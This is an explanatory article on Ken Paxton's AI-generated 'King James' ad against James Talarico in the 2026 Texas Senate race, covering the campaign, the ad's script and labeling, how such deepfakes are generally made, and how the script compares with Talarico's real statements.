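# Ken Paxton's AI-generated "King James" ad against James Talarico

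## Who were Ken Paxton and James Talarico, and what was at stake in their race?

"King James" is a campaign ad that Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the United States Senate in Texas, released in September 2026. In it, a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, Paxton's Democratic opponent, recites a mock scripture about God and gender. Talarico never gave the recital. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reported that Paxton's campaign generated the figure with artificial intelligence (AI) and based its speech on things Talarico had said over the years, altering some wording and leaving out some context. The ad drew attention partly because it was realistic and partly because a major party's nominee had put his own name to it in a race that could decide which party controlled the Senate.

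The press called the ad a deepfake, meaning realistic video, images or audio, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to say or do something they didn't. Viewers could tell who sponsored the ad. Candidates for federal office in the United States state in their broadcast ads that they approved them, and The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) described Paxton appearing at the end of "King James" to do so.

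Other Republican groups had already run AI-generated ads against Talarico that year, and the practice had grown fast across the country. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, cited an estimate from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. The estimate put campaign spending on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads at more than $137 million for the 2026 election cycle, up from $50,000 in the 2024 elections. Because "enhanced" is a loose term, the larger figure probably includes many ads with no fake candidate in them.

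### The candidates

Paxton was in his third term as Texas attorney general, the state's elected chief legal officer. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) described him as a close ally of President Donald Trump who campaigned on immigration enforcement and conservative policies. He had also faced accusations for years. In May 2023 the Texas House of Representatives impeached him on charges of corruption and abuse of office, although his own party controlled the chamber. In a Texas impeachment, the House brings the charges and the Senate holds a trial to decide whether to remove the official. The Senate acquitted Paxton on every charge, and he stayed in office.

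Some of the accusations against Paxton came from senior members of his staff, who reported his conduct to the FBI and later argued that he had fired them in violation of the state's whistleblower law. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the director of a group supporting Talarico put the cost to taxpayers at $6.6 million for those former employees and $5.1 million for the impeachment trial. Paxton had also faced felony fraud charges, which were no longer pending by 2026.

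Paxton won his party's nomination despite these scandals. Texas parties choose their candidates in primary elections, with a runoff between the top two if nobody wins more than half of the vote. Paxton and Senator John Cornyn, who was seeking a fifth term, advanced to a runoff after finishing ahead of Representative Wesley Hunt in the March primary. Senate Republicans favored Cornyn, and party leaders warned that Paxton might lose the seat in November. *TX Senate Ad Analysis* (2026), by the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, counted $69 million of ads supporting Cornyn by late February and $4.1 million supporting Paxton. The Texas Tribune put Cornyn's ad campaign against Paxton at roughly $100 million, much of it about the same scandals. Trump endorsed Paxton a week before the runoff, and on May 26 Paxton won by nearly 28 percentage points.

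Talarico, who was 37, had a much shorter public record. *Talarico pulls off the unthinkable, breaking Texas Democrats' three-decade losing streak* (Drusch and Fitzgerald, 2026) noted that he had taught in a public school in San Antonio and described his message as one of civility. He had represented part of the Austin area in the Texas House since 2018. He was also a Presbyterian studying at a seminary, a college that trains Protestant ministers, and he often spoke about his faith on the campaign trail.

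In March, Talarico beat Jasmine Crockett, a US House member from Dallas, in a primary that was closer than Paxton's runoff. With 85% of polling locations reporting, he had 53.1% of the vote to her 45.6%, enough to avoid a runoff (Schneider, 2026, *James Talarico beats Jasmine Crockett in Democratic primary for U.S. Senate*). Crockett conceded the next morning and urged Democrats to unite. Talarico admitted that he had struggled to win over Black Texans, whose votes Democrats depend on. But he won his nomination almost three months before Paxton did, which gave him time to introduce himself to general-election voters.

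### Why the seat mattered

The US Senate has 100 members, two from each state, who serve six-year terms. It confirms federal judges and senior officials, and no federal law passes without its consent. Republicans held 53 seats before the election, and Democrats needed a net gain of four to take control, as News From The States reported in March. A gain of three would have split the chamber evenly, and the vice president, a Republican, casts the deciding vote in a tie. Democrats had few places where they might gain seats, so they probably had to win Texas. Republicans also thought they needed Texas. "We flat have to win there," John Thune, the party's Senate leader, said in an interview that The Texas Tribune quoted in early September.

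For three decades Texas would not have figured in such calculations. The last Democrat to win a Senate race there was Lloyd Bentsen in 1988, and the party had not won an election for any statewide office, such as governor, attorney general or senator, since 1994. Democrats still won local offices and congressional districts in the big cities, but Republicans could count on every office for which the whole state voted. Trump carried Texas by nearly 14 points in 2024.

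Democrats had hoped to win Senate races in Texas before, and lost. In 2018, Beto O'Rourke raised nearly $45 million more than the Republican senator Ted Cruz but lost by 2.6 points. In 2024, Colin Allred raised nearly $21 million more than Cruz and lost by 8.5 points, according to The Texas Tribune's (2026) review of the candidates' finances. When the 2026 matchup was settled in May, OPB's *Texas general election matchups are finally set* (2026) called it the Democrats' best hope in a long time, but warned that the party "often gets ahead of itself in Texas."

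By September, though, several analysts rated the race a toss-up, and Talarico led narrowly in the polls on average. He won on November 3, and Texas was among the seats that gave Democrats their majority (Henderson, 2026, *Texas Senate Race*).

### The money

In 2026, a candidate's own campaign committee could accept up to $3,500 from one person for each election. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Its ads may praise one candidate or attack the other, and they carry no candidate's statement of approval. "King James" came from Paxton's own committee, which had far less money than Talarico's.

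Texas has 20 media markets, and Thune estimated that running one ad statewide costs $8 million a week on television alone. Talarico ran nearly all of the race's broadcast ads over the summer. *Talarico dominates Texas airwaves while Paxton stays quiet* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported on August 20 that he had outspent Paxton on advertising by more than 200 to 1, and that Republican groups were still deciding whether to advertise.

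On September 5, MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, disclosed that it would spend at least $10 million in Texas. It did so in a filing with the Federal Election Commission, the agency that collects campaign finance reports. Half the money would pay for ads promoting Paxton and half for ads against Talarico, Banco reported for Reuters. Trump had said the day before that he planned to spend between $400 million and $500 million on the midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term. The $10 million was a small part of that budget and would not buy much in a state as large as Texas. But the choice of state was significant, because this was the group's first spending of the general election and it went to a seat that Republicans had long been able to take for granted.

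Much larger sums followed. Texas PAC, a super PAC with ties to Thune's allies in the Senate Leadership Fund, spent $181.9 million on the general election. America PAC, which belongs to the billionaire Elon Musk, spent $47.3 million, and MAGA Inc. itself reached $37.7 million. These totals come from PaidForPolitics' *Texas Senate 2026* (2026), a compilation of federal filings. The balance between the two sides turned over within two months:

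| Measure | Talarico's side | Paxton's side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' own general-election advertising, to early September | $40.1 million | about $264,000 | The Texas Tribune |
| All general-election advertising, to early September | $41.7 million | $24.3 million | The Texas Tribune |
| Candidates' fundraising since January 2025, as of October | $136.9 million | $35.6 million | The Texas Tribune |
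| Outside groups' general-election spending, to November 9 | $109.3 million | $307.7 million | PaidForPolitics |

The last row somewhat overstates Paxton's advantage on the air. Broadcasters charge candidates a discounted rate that super PACs do not get, so a dollar from Talarico's campaign bought more television time than a dollar from Texas PAC. Still, of the $307.7 million that outside groups spent on Paxton's side, $214.7 million went to attacks on Talarico. Paxton's own campaign began its first major round of ads at $300,000 a week. "King James" was therefore one of many attacks on Talarico, and outside groups paid for most of them.

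In late September, Schneider (2026) reported in *Paxton-Talarico contest on course to demolish Texas record for campaign spending* that the candidates and their super PACs had spent more than $153 million on ads, and that AdImpact expected the total to more than double. AdImpact's *Texas Senate Ad Spending Hits $573M* put the final count well above that and ranked the contest as the most expensive on record for any office below the presidency.

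### Corruption against radicalism

Both campaigns had chosen their main arguments by the night of the runoff and had changed them little by the end of August. Talarico's was corruption. As soon as news organizations called the runoff for Paxton, Talarico released a video, "The People vs. Ken Paxton," and then began a tour of Texas under the same name. He tied Paxton's impeachment to a broader complaint that billionaire donors had bought the political system and left working people to pay for it. That let him talk about Paxton's scandals and the cost of living in the same speech.

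Talarico was slower to attack Paxton in his paid television ads. By late August he had spent about $29 million, nearly all of it on positive spots about his teaching, his grandfather and the price of groceries and other necessities. The Texas Tribune then reported his first negative television ad of the race, "Most Corrupt," which focused on Paxton's impeachment and real estate holdings. Cornyn had spent heavily on similar charges and lost badly, but Talarico argued that a general electorate, with its independents and Democrats, would care more about the scandals than Republican primary voters had.

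Paxton portrayed Talarico as a radical. In his victory speech, he called him the most extreme one that Democrats had ever nominated and tried out nicknames such as "Tofu Talarico" and "Six-Gender Jimmy." His first ad of the general election, released the next day, contrasted a photograph of Paxton and Trump with clips of Talarico and called Talarico "too low-T for Texas," slang for low testosterone. The clips came from several years of recordings. Talarico had said in one legislative debate that God is nonbinary, had spoken of six biological sexes in another, and in 2022 had promised to run a "non-meat" campaign for environmental reasons.

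In June a Paxton campaign ad also accused Talarico of posing as a moderate while hiding a radical record on transgender issues, oil and gas, and taxes, Berkemeyer reported in *Ken Paxton Says 'Texans Deserve The Truth' About 'Hypocrite' Talarico*. Paxton's adviser Nick Maddux repeated the charge in August, responding to "Most Corrupt" by saying that Talarico was trying to distract voters from "his own far-left record."

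Talarico told CBS News that he regretted some of his recorded statements, and accused Paxton of "intentionally clipping my cringey comments to distract from his career of corruption." He also denied being a vegan, and his campaign had photographs of him eating a turkey leg as evidence.

Some Republican advertisers focused on issues other than religion and gender. MAGA Inc.'s first two ads in Texas were about taxes, and other groups attacked Talarico's vote on a bill to restrict land sales to buyers with links to China. Paxton's campaign kept using Talarico's old remarks. It released "King James" to coincide with the Republican Midterm Convention in Dallas, the San Antonio Current reported. In May, the campaign had used recordings of Talarico to argue that he was a radical, and in "King James" it made the same argument with an AI-generated Talarico speaking from a script.

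## What does the ad show, and how was it made and labeled?

The title "King James" is a pun on Talarico's first name and the King James Bible, the 1611 English translation that was the standard Bible of English-speaking Protestants for centuries. Kovacs (2026) made the pun explicit in the headline of *‘Twisted’*, written for the conservative site WorldNetDaily, by changing the Bible's name to the "King James Talarico Bible." The ad's title presents Talarico as a man who has issued his own scripture. The year before the ad, Paxton had urged students in Texas to say the Lord's Prayer in its King James wording, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. He was promoting a law that lets school districts set aside class time for prayer.

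### The script

Most of the ad is a speech by the AI-generated Talarico. The Advocate described him as rewriting the Bible, and the San Antonio Current as reading fake passages from it. Neither described the setting. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), an article from a conservative outlet that welcomed the ad, quotes the lines in order. The speech begins with imitations of three famous verses:

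| Verse | King James Bible | The ad |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis 1:1 | "In the beginning God created the heaven and the earth" | "In the beginning, God was nonbinary, and he wasn't a Christian" |
| Genesis 1:3 | "And God said, Let there be light: and there was light" | "And God said, 'Let there be six genders.' And there were" |
| John 3:16 | "For God so loved the world, that he gave his only begotten Son" | "Then God so loved the world that He gave us His only Son" |

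The two lines from Genesis open the Bible's account of creation. The ad keeps their rhythm and God's instantly fulfilled command, but replaces the heavens and the light with gender. It changes the verse from John more radically, replacing the promise of everlasting life for whoever believes in the Son with a description of him as "a radical feminist" who "never asked people to worship Him."

Despite the title, the English is mostly modern. The script uses "wasn't" and, like several recent translations, leaves out "begotten." The parody therefore depends on viewers recognizing how the verses begin, which most churchgoers would.

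The AI-generated Talarico then drops the biblical style and says, "Look, I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity," a line adapted from a real remark. It sounds like a casual confession in an interview, so viewers could easily mistake it for a genuine recording, whereas few would believe Talarico had read "Let there be six genders" aloud in earnest.

A narrator then says, "James Talarico, wrong for Texas." The AI-generated Talarico returns to say that "America is not a Christian nation," and the narrator adds, "And wrong for America too." Finally, Paxton appears on screen and says that he approved the message.

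In Blaze Media's version, the AI-generated Talarico speaks about 65 of the roughly 75 words before the approval statement, so nearly the whole attack comes from the imitation. The narrator never explains what is wrong with Talarico's views or mentions Paxton's.

The Advocate called the performance "a seamless monologue," and this continuity is the main difference between this ad and Paxton's May ad, which used real clips. When an editor joins clips from several years, the room, clothes and sound change at each cut, so viewers can tell they are watching a selection. An AI-generated speaker can deliver the same material as one continuous statement of belief. Blaze host Pat Gray defended the ad by arguing that Talarico had said all of it, but acknowledged that Talarico had not said it "right after each other."

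### Release and airing

The ad was out by Tuesday, September 8, when Kovacs wrote about it, eight weeks before the election. The San Antonio Current said the release was timed to coincide with the Republican Midterm Convention, which opened in Dallas the next day. The Texas Tribune (2026) described the opening day as essentially a long campaign rally where Talarico was one of many Democratic villains, along with Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Bernie Sanders. So political reporters and Republican activists were already paying attention to Texas when the ad appeared.

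The ad circulated online. The San Antonio Current credited its image of the ad to Paxton's account on X, and The Advocate embedded a YouTube copy. It is less clear whether the ad also ran on television. Gore (2026) wrote in a September 15 fact-check, *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, that Paxton "is running" the ad, but people also use that phrase for online ads.

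The campaign's spending suggests that "King James" had little or no television time at first. By early September, the campaign had spent little on ads, and most of that went to digital platforms, according to The Texas Tribune. On September 15, Birenbaum (2026) reported in *Paxton campaign makes first major ad buy in Senate race* that the campaign was starting its first substantial broadcast buy. That money went to two other ads, both about the economy, in the South Texas markets of Harlingen, Laredo and Corpus Christi.

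One of those ads promoted Paxton's plan for tax deductions on expenses such as health insurance premiums and the down payment on a home. The other accused Talarico of wanting higher taxes, and its narrator called him "Tala-broke," a pun on "rico," the Spanish word for rich. Polls regularly found that the cost of living was voters' top concern, Birenbaum noted, so it made sense to spend scarce money on ads about it. A provocative video about God and gender could spread through social media and news coverage at little cost. Paxton's campaign may still have bought airtime for "King James" later, or in small amounts.

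The ad was suitable for television, however. Its spoken approval statement is required only in broadcast ads, so Paxton would not have needed one in a video meant only for the internet. The Advocate, Axios and the San Antonio Current did not give a running time, but the ad probably fit a standard 30-second spot. Its 75-word script takes about half a minute to say at an ordinary pace, and slightly faster delivery would leave room for the approval statement.

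### The AI label

Viewers could tell from Paxton's approval statement who was responsible for the ad, but not that the Talarico in it was fake. Disclosing that requires an AI label, which is text stating that AI generated some or all of what viewers see. The Advocate, Axios and the San Antonio Current all reported that AI had generated the footage. None reported the wording, size, position or time on screen of any label in the ad, or mentioned separate online and broadcast versions.

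How well a label works depends on its size, color, placement and time on screen. Viewers are unlikely to miss large type that stays up for the whole speech. A few pale words in a corner for two seconds would also count as a label, but many people watching on a phone would not see them.

Anyone can crop a video or repost a few seconds of it online, which may remove a label that appears only at the start or along one edge. A short clip could also leave out Paxton's approval statement, which comes after everything the AI-generated Talarico says. Someone who saw only the line about hating Christianity could therefore miss both the label and the sponsor.

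### Who made it, and how people make such videos

The Advocate asked Paxton's campaign why it had manufactured footage of Talarico when it could have used real video. The campaign did not respond. The Advocate, Axios and the San Antonio Current attributed the ad to the campaign but did not report a production company, the software used or the cost.

Campaign finance filings would not necessarily show the ad's cost. Federal campaign committees must list each vendor they pay more than $200 in an election cycle, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. But one payment to a consulting firm for "media production" can cover several ads, and the committee generally does not have to list what the firm then paid for subcontractors or software.

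Producers of such videos usually begin by collecting photographs, video and sound recordings of the person, though Paxton's campaign may have used a different method. Collecting this material is easy for a politician like Talarico, who had years of legislative debates, interviews and sermons behind him and whose own television ads showed his face clearly and in good light.

The producer then clones the voice with software that analyzes a recording for the qualities that make a speaker recognizable, such as pitch, accent and rhythm. The software can turn any text into speech with those qualities, even if the speaker never said any of the words. Some systems need less than a minute of recorded speech, although longer and cleaner recordings usually give better results.

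For the picture, there are several options:

- **Altering real footage.** The producer takes an existing video of the person, and software redraws the mouth and lower face, frame by frame, to match the new soundtrack. The room, clothes and gestures remain real.
- **Replacing an actor's face.** An actor performs the script, and software substitutes the target's face while keeping the actor's expressions and movements.
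- **Generating the whole scene.** The producer gives a video model some reference images of the person and a written description of the setting and action. The model, which has learned from a very large collection of videos, creates every frame. Some models, including Google's Veo 3 from 2025, generate speech along with the picture, so the lips and the sound match from the start.

Producers often make several takes, discard those with visible errors such as distorted hands, and assemble the rest in ordinary editing software, where they add the narrator, music and any on-screen text. Any visible AI label is normally part of this final edit, so the producer chooses its size and how long it stays on screen.

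It is hard to tell which of these methods produced "King James." A model could have generated the entire scene in which Talarico reads from a mock Bible, or, since Talarico has preached, a producer could have started with real footage of him in a church and changed the words. The original file might provide better evidence. Some AI tools put an invisible watermark in the video or attach a record of how it was made, and an investigator with the right detector can sometimes identify the tool. Copies from social media are less useful because platforms often remove the attached record when they process an upload.

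## How much of the script did Talarico really say?

Talarico had said something close to most of the lines in "King James." The closest matches come from a floor speech and a committee debate in the Texas House, two sermons and two podcasts. One line, about Jesus never asking people to worship him, has no clear source, and two others each differ from the original by a word that changes the meaning. Gore, writing for FactCheck.org, concluded that the AI-generated Talarico repeated several real statements about religion and gender identity, but that some lacked context.

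Much of the record comes from conservative outlets that went through Talarico's old recordings during the campaign. The Federalist's *James Talarico Described Himself As A ‘Christian Who Hates Christianity’* (2026) published audio from a podcast, and Emmons's *James Talarico says he 'hates Christianity' in interview with 'transqueer' theologian* transcribed a longer passage of it. Wheeler's *Talarico Says ‘God Is Not A Christian’ In Unearthed Sermon* reported on a sermon from 2023, and Blaze Media's *Jesus was not ‘a feminist’* quoted one from 2022. The Christian Post covered his remarks on whether the United States is a Christian nation. Several of these articles are openly hostile, but they quote Talarico at some length and preserve much of the reasoning that the ad leaves out.

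| The ad | Talarico's words | Occasion | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | "God is nonbinary" | Speech on the Texas House floor, 2021 | Biblical opening and past tense added; argument about transgender children cut | The Texas Tribune |
| "and he wasn't a Christian" | "God is not a Presbyterian. God is not a Christian." | Sermon in Austin, October 22, 2023 | Moved to the creation story; argument about religious labels cut | Wheeler |
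| "Let there be six genders" | "there are many more than two biological sexes — in fact, there are six" | Texas House committee debate, April 2021 | "Sexes" became "genders"; a claim about science became a command from God | The Texas Tribune |
| "a radical feminist" | "Jesus was a feminist" | Sermon, 2022 | "Radical" added; examples from the Gospels cut | Blaze Media |
| "never asked people to worship Him" | No clear source | Unknown | Unknown | None |
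| "Look, I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity" | "I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity, right?" | *Activist Theology* podcast, March 2021 | "Look" added; explanation cut | The Federalist |
| "America is not a Christian nation" | "not a Christian nation" | *Vote Common Good* podcast, January 13 episode | Reasoning about Christian nationalism cut | The Christian Post |

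The AI-generated Talarico delivers only the last two lines in the table in ordinary modern speech, and they are among the closest to the real Talarico's words. The looser matches are all in the mock scripture, where the writers had to fit his remarks to famous verses. A viewer who took the mock scripture as parody and the modern speech as quotation would therefore have been roughly right about the wording, though nothing in the ad suggests making that distinction.

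### Why Talarico called God nonbinary

Talarico made the remark while opposing a bill that required public school students to play on sports teams matching their biological sex. The Texas Tribune reported that he accused Republican colleagues of twisting Bible passages to "justify hurting children," which he called a special kind of sin.

*You're wrong, Ken Paxton*, an opinion article in the Jewish newspaper The Forward, quotes Talarico's argument in full. He pointed out that the first two lines of Genesis, in the original Hebrew, use two words for God, a masculine noun for divinity and a feminine noun for spirit. The words are *elohim*, the God who creates the heavens and the earth, and *ruach*, the spirit that moves over the waters. He concluded that God is "both masculine and feminine and everything in between."

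He then turned to Genesis 1:26, in which God speaks in the plural and proposes making humans "in our image." Blaze Media's *Talarico desperately walks back ‘God is nonbinary’ claim* (2026) quotes this part of the speech. Talarico took the plural as a sign of "the infinite multitude of God." He reasoned that if human beings in all their variety reflect that multitude, then transgender children do too, and there is nothing wrong with them. The sentence about God was a step toward that conclusion, which the ad omits.

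Talarico was right about the Hebrew nouns, and the verb that goes with "spirit" in Genesis 1:2 is also feminine. But grammatical gender is weak evidence about what a word refers to. The Forward makes this point about the masculine pronouns for God, noting that traditional Hebrew has no neuter, so the words for socks and houses are masculine too. The same reasoning weakens Talarico's use of the feminine noun for spirit. The better evidence for his view is Genesis 1:27, where God creates both male and female in the divine image, and other passages that compare God to a mother. The Forward also cites the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, for whom God has no form and therefore no gender.

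Many traditional Christians would agree with that much. The Catechism of the Catholic Church teaches that God is neither man nor woman. The word "nonbinary" is harder for them to accept, because it now usually describes a person who identifies as neither exclusively male nor exclusively female. The Forward accused Paxton of wanting voters to imagine God as nonbinary the way a teenager might be, but acknowledged that Talarico had made the remark in a debate about transgender children. Talarico evidently chose the word for that association. A churchgoer could believe that God is beyond gender and still object to a politician borrowing a term from modern debates about identity, especially when the Bible so often calls God Father and King. The Dallas Express listed the remark among several it judged to diverge from historic Christian teaching.

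In 2021, Talarico quoted a verse from Genesis and drew a conclusion from it. The ad barely changes the wording of his conclusion, but presents it as the text of Genesis in place of the verse he quoted.

### From six sexes to six genders

Talarico made the remark about six sexes in April 2021, during a committee debate on a bill by state Representative Cole Hefner, a Republican. The bill would have required public school students to play on sports teams matching the sex on their birth certificates, and a version of it became law later that year. Talarico asked Hefner how the bill would affect intersex children, who are born without some of the typical physical traits of one sex, The Texas Tribune reported.

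A birth certificate normally records a child as male or female, but for some children the classification is uncertain or later turns out not to match how their bodies develop. Talarico said that science recognized more than two biological sexes, that there were six, and that the number had surprised him too. To support this, he listed variations in the sex chromosomes. Most people have either two X chromosomes or one X and one Y, but some have, for example, a single X or two Xs and a Y. His point, he told Hefner, was that "sex is a spectrum and oftentimes it can be very ambiguous."

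The context makes the remark easier to understand but does not make it correct. The chromosomal variations are real, but doctors do not usually count each one as a separate sex, and most people with two Xs and a Y develop as male. Six is not a standard number either, because more than six combinations of sex chromosomes are known, and some intersex people have the common XX or XY. Critics could fairly say that Talarico drew too large a claim from a sound observation about a small group of children.

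Paxton's campaign kept only the number six from Talarico's remark. It replaced "biological sexes" with "genders," although gender usually refers to a person's identity or social role and Talarico had been talking about chromosomes. It also cited God instead of modern science as the authority for the number, and cut the references to intersex children and the sports bill, so the remark no longer appears as an answer to a question.

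Paxton knew the original wording. *Ken Paxton falsely claims James Talarico is a vegan* (McCullough, 2026) reported that on the night he won the runoff, Paxton said Talarico thought "there's actually six biological sexes." In a speech transcribed in Grabien's *Ken Paxton Says James Talarico’s Stance that Modern Science Has Proved We*, he again said "six sexes" and attributed the claim to modern science. But he had also called Talarico "Six-Gender Jimmy," and other Republicans had been using "genders" since March, when the White House adviser Stephen Miller asked which of the six Talarico was. The campaign may have used "genders" because the word was already familiar, or because many people treat "sex" and "gender" as synonyms. Either way, the change made a claim about biology sound like one about identity, which suited an ad whose first line calls God nonbinary.

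### Why "a Christian who hates Christianity" kept coming back

The line about hating Christianity is nearly word for word what Talarico said, and the main problem is what follows it. He said it in March 2021 on *Activist Theology*, a podcast hosted by the theologian Roberto Che Henderson-Espinoza and the minister Anna Golladay. They had been discussing whether electoral politics could bring about moral change, and Talarico had complained that the left had given up moral language to the right.

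Henderson-Espinoza then asked whether going to seminary would help Talarico achieve anything, since a seminary is part of a "dominant system." In Emmons' transcript, Henderson-Espinoza ends by asking "how do we opt out of these systems that we're conscripted into" and still live an imaginative life. Talarico agreed and said he always thought of himself as a Christian who hated Christianity. In answer to that question, "Christianity" most naturally means the religion as an institution, which can absorb people who join it in order to change it.

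He immediately went on to say that he always got drawn back in because no political philosophy or economic theory offered anything "as truly radical or revolutionary as the teachings of that barefoot Rabbi." He thought Jesus' teachings resembled those of the Buddha and other mystical traditions, but said he could not find quite the same "inversion of values" anywhere else. He was probably referring to the Gospels' reversal of ordinary rank, in which the last become first.

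The ad drops this explanation. Without it, a description of an uneasy but continuing attachment sounds like a confession of bad faith. The word "Look," which the campaign added at the start, also makes the sentence sound like something Talarico volunteered, when he was answering a question about institutions. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did James Talarico say he is “a Christian who hates Christianity”?* (2026), a summary of a fact-check from June, rated the quotation true but noted that posts sharing it often left out the wider discussion.

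The full answer also contains material that Talarico's opponents could have used. He said that Christianity could be powerful in American politics because so many of his opponents shared the tradition, and he called Jesus a "socialist anarchist" from ancient Palestine. He hoped that people on the left could use the country's shared moral language to change its culture. The Federalist took this as evidence that he wanted to turn Christianity into a vehicle for Marxism. He may instead have wanted to persuade Christians by appealing to beliefs they already held, as politicians of both parties do. The missing passage therefore counters the charge that he hated the faith, but people can still argue about how he proposed to use it.

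When the audio resurfaced in June, Talarico's spokesperson JT Ennis did not dispute that it was genuine. He told The Washington Times (2026) that a seminarian who had dedicated his life to the teachings of Jesus "obviously doesn't hate Christianity," and that Talarico fought religious corruption when he saw it. Paxton took the line literally. At a campaign event covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he quoted Talarico as saying, "I'm a Christian, but I hate Christianity," and said he had never met a Christian who had said that. Paxton's version omits "I always think of myself as," which made the original sound more like a wry self-description. The AI-generated ad stayed closer to Talarico's actual words on this line than Paxton did in his speeches.

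### The other four lines

The line "God is not a Christian" comes from a sermon of nearly 20 minutes that Talarico gave at his home church, St. Andrew's Presbyterian in Austin. The sermon was titled "God Is Not Christian: Confronting Christian Nationalism." In the passage that Wheeler quotes, Talarico said there were many pathways to the sacred and cited the Muslim mystic Rumi on the difference between religion and love. He argued that God is too big for human categories, so God is not a Presbyterian, a Christian or even a noun. He objected to religion that gets in the way of love between neighbors, and he went on to call Christian nationalism "a cancer on our religion."

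Taken literally, the ad's line is hardly controversial, since few Christians would insist that God belongs to a denomination. The more contentious part of the sermon was the suggestion that other religions also lead to God. Wheeler objected that this appeared to reject a passage in the Gospel of John in which Jesus is the only way to God. If Paxton's campaign had played that part of the recording, it would have shown voters a real theological disagreement. Instead, the line in the ad makes Talarico sound as if he were denying that the Christian God is the God of the Bible.

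Talarico based his claim that Jesus was a feminist on how Jesus treats women in the Gospels. In the 2022 sermon that Blaze Media quotes, he said that Jesus talked with women, learned from them, healed them and trusted them at a time when social norms discouraged it. His main example was the Syrophoenician woman, a foreigner who asks Jesus to heal her daughter. Jesus at first refuses, but grants the request after she answers him. Talarico called her the only person ever to beat Jesus in a debate, and said that the church should start listening to women again. The Blaze host Allie Beth Stuckey replied that Jesus is God and therefore all-knowing, so he could not lose an argument to the woman or learn anything new from her. Stuckey said he used the exchange to teach the people around him about faith.

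The quoted part of the sermon does not contain "radical." The addition matters because "radical feminist" can mean an extreme feminist or a follower of a particular school of feminist thought, whereas Talarico was describing how a first-century teacher behaved. He may have said "radical feminist" elsewhere. He did call the teachings of Jesus radical on the podcast, and the ad's writers may have combined the two remarks. They could also have taken the phrase from an earlier AI-generated ad. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, released one in June in which a fake Talarico proclaims that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist."

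The line about worship is the hardest to assess because neither The Advocate nor Axios traced it to a particular speech or sermon. Pat Gray implied in his defense of the ad that this line was real too, but Blaze Media gave no date or occasion for it. Progressive preachers often contrast worshipping Jesus with following him, so Talarico may well have said something similar. But without the original, nobody can tell whether the campaign quoted him, paraphrased him or invented the line. In the ad it sounds like a denial that Jesus is divine, which many Christians would consider one of the most serious charges in the script.

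On the *Vote Common Good* podcast, Talarico said that the United States was not a Christian nation even though its founding documents drew on the "radical teachings of Jesus," according to The Christian Post. He was rejecting Christian nationalism, broadly the belief that the country is a Christian nation and that its government should keep it one. He described it as an attempt to dominate neighbors instead of loving them. In office, he had also led opposition to a bill to put the Ten Commandments in public schools, The Christian Post reported.

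The phrase could refer to the country's population, its history or its laws. Most Americans who belong to a religion are Christians, and Talarico allowed that Christian ideas had influenced the founding. His objection was about political power. The ad gives only the conclusion, and the narrator follows it with "And wrong for America too," so a viewer could easily take the phrase as contempt for the country's Christians. Still, of the seven claims, this is probably the one Talarico would have been most willing to repeat word for word.

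### Did he change his position?

By the time "King James" appeared, Talarico had spent months explaining his old remarks. In February he defended "God is nonbinary" in a statement to The Texas Tribune by citing the Apostle Paul, who wrote in Galatians that there is neither male nor female in Christ. He said anyone with a problem should take it up with Paul. By mid-March, just after he won the primary, he had also called the remark "provocative" and said he meant that God was beyond gender. He told The New York Times that he stood by the principles behind his old comments but would probably have phrased them differently.

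He gave a similar answer in two other interviews. WFMD reported that he told Tim Miller of The Bulwark, on a podcast, that the statement was perhaps politically provocative but not theologically controversial. He told CNN much the same, according to Grabien's transcript, *James Talarico Defends His Remarks, ‘God Is Non-Binary’*, and added that he had spoken when "extremists" in the legislature were picking on school kids who were different.

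The day after Paxton won the runoff, Ed O'Keefe of CBS News asked Talarico about the remark again. Talarico said he had been "intentionally provocative" and that God could not be defined by human categories, Mediaite's *James Talarico Admits He Regrets 'Cringey' Comments* reported. He also went further than before, saying he regretted some "cringey" comments and that some had "missed the mark," according to Fox News. When O'Keefe asked whether he still believed in six biological sexes, he answered, "I know there are two sexes, men and women." He added that a very small percentage of people had chromosomal abnormalities and deserved dignity and respect, The Daily Wire reported.

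Conservative critics thought Talarico was retreating from his earlier remarks because of the general election. The Washington Examiner's *James Talarico’s problematic ‘God is nonbinary’ timeline* (2026) called the retreat "politically timed and motivated" and argued that he could not dismiss the line as an old excess, because he had indignantly defended it only a month before. A column in the Altoona Mirror (2026) made a similar complaint about his claim that there are six sexes, which he had once presented as established by modern science and now wished to revise.

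Both articles also disputed his use of Galatians, arguing that the passage is about the unity of human beings in Christ and has nothing to do with God's nature or modern ideas of gender. They have a point about what the verse covers. Paul lists divisions among people (Jew and Greek, slave and free, male and female) and tells his readers that they are all one, but he does not describe God. Genesis was a better text for Talarico's point, but the argument from Hebrew takes longer to explain in an interview.

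The charge that he changed his position is stronger for his claim about six sexes than for his claim that God is nonbinary. He apologized more for his phrasing about God as the year went on, and the timing suggests that the election influenced him, but he kept the theological claim. In another interview, which Grabien's *Talarico* transcribed, he again said that he had been provocative and that human categories could not define God. At a CNN town hall in October, he defended the idea again and said that the late conservative activist Charlie Kirk had made the same point, according to The Advocate's *Republicans attacked James Talarico over ‘God is nonbinary’* (2026). On the number of sexes, his answer changed from "many more than two" to "two." He still acknowledged the chromosomal variations in 2026, but he had stopped counting them as additional sexes.

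The ad has Talarico proclaim in September that there are six genders, more than three months after he had said on national television that there were two sexes. The script does not indicate that the line is based on a remark he made five years earlier. Voters could reasonably prefer to judge him by what he said before he was running for the Senate, but the ad did not give them both statements to compare.

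### Real statements, altered words, missing context and an invented recital

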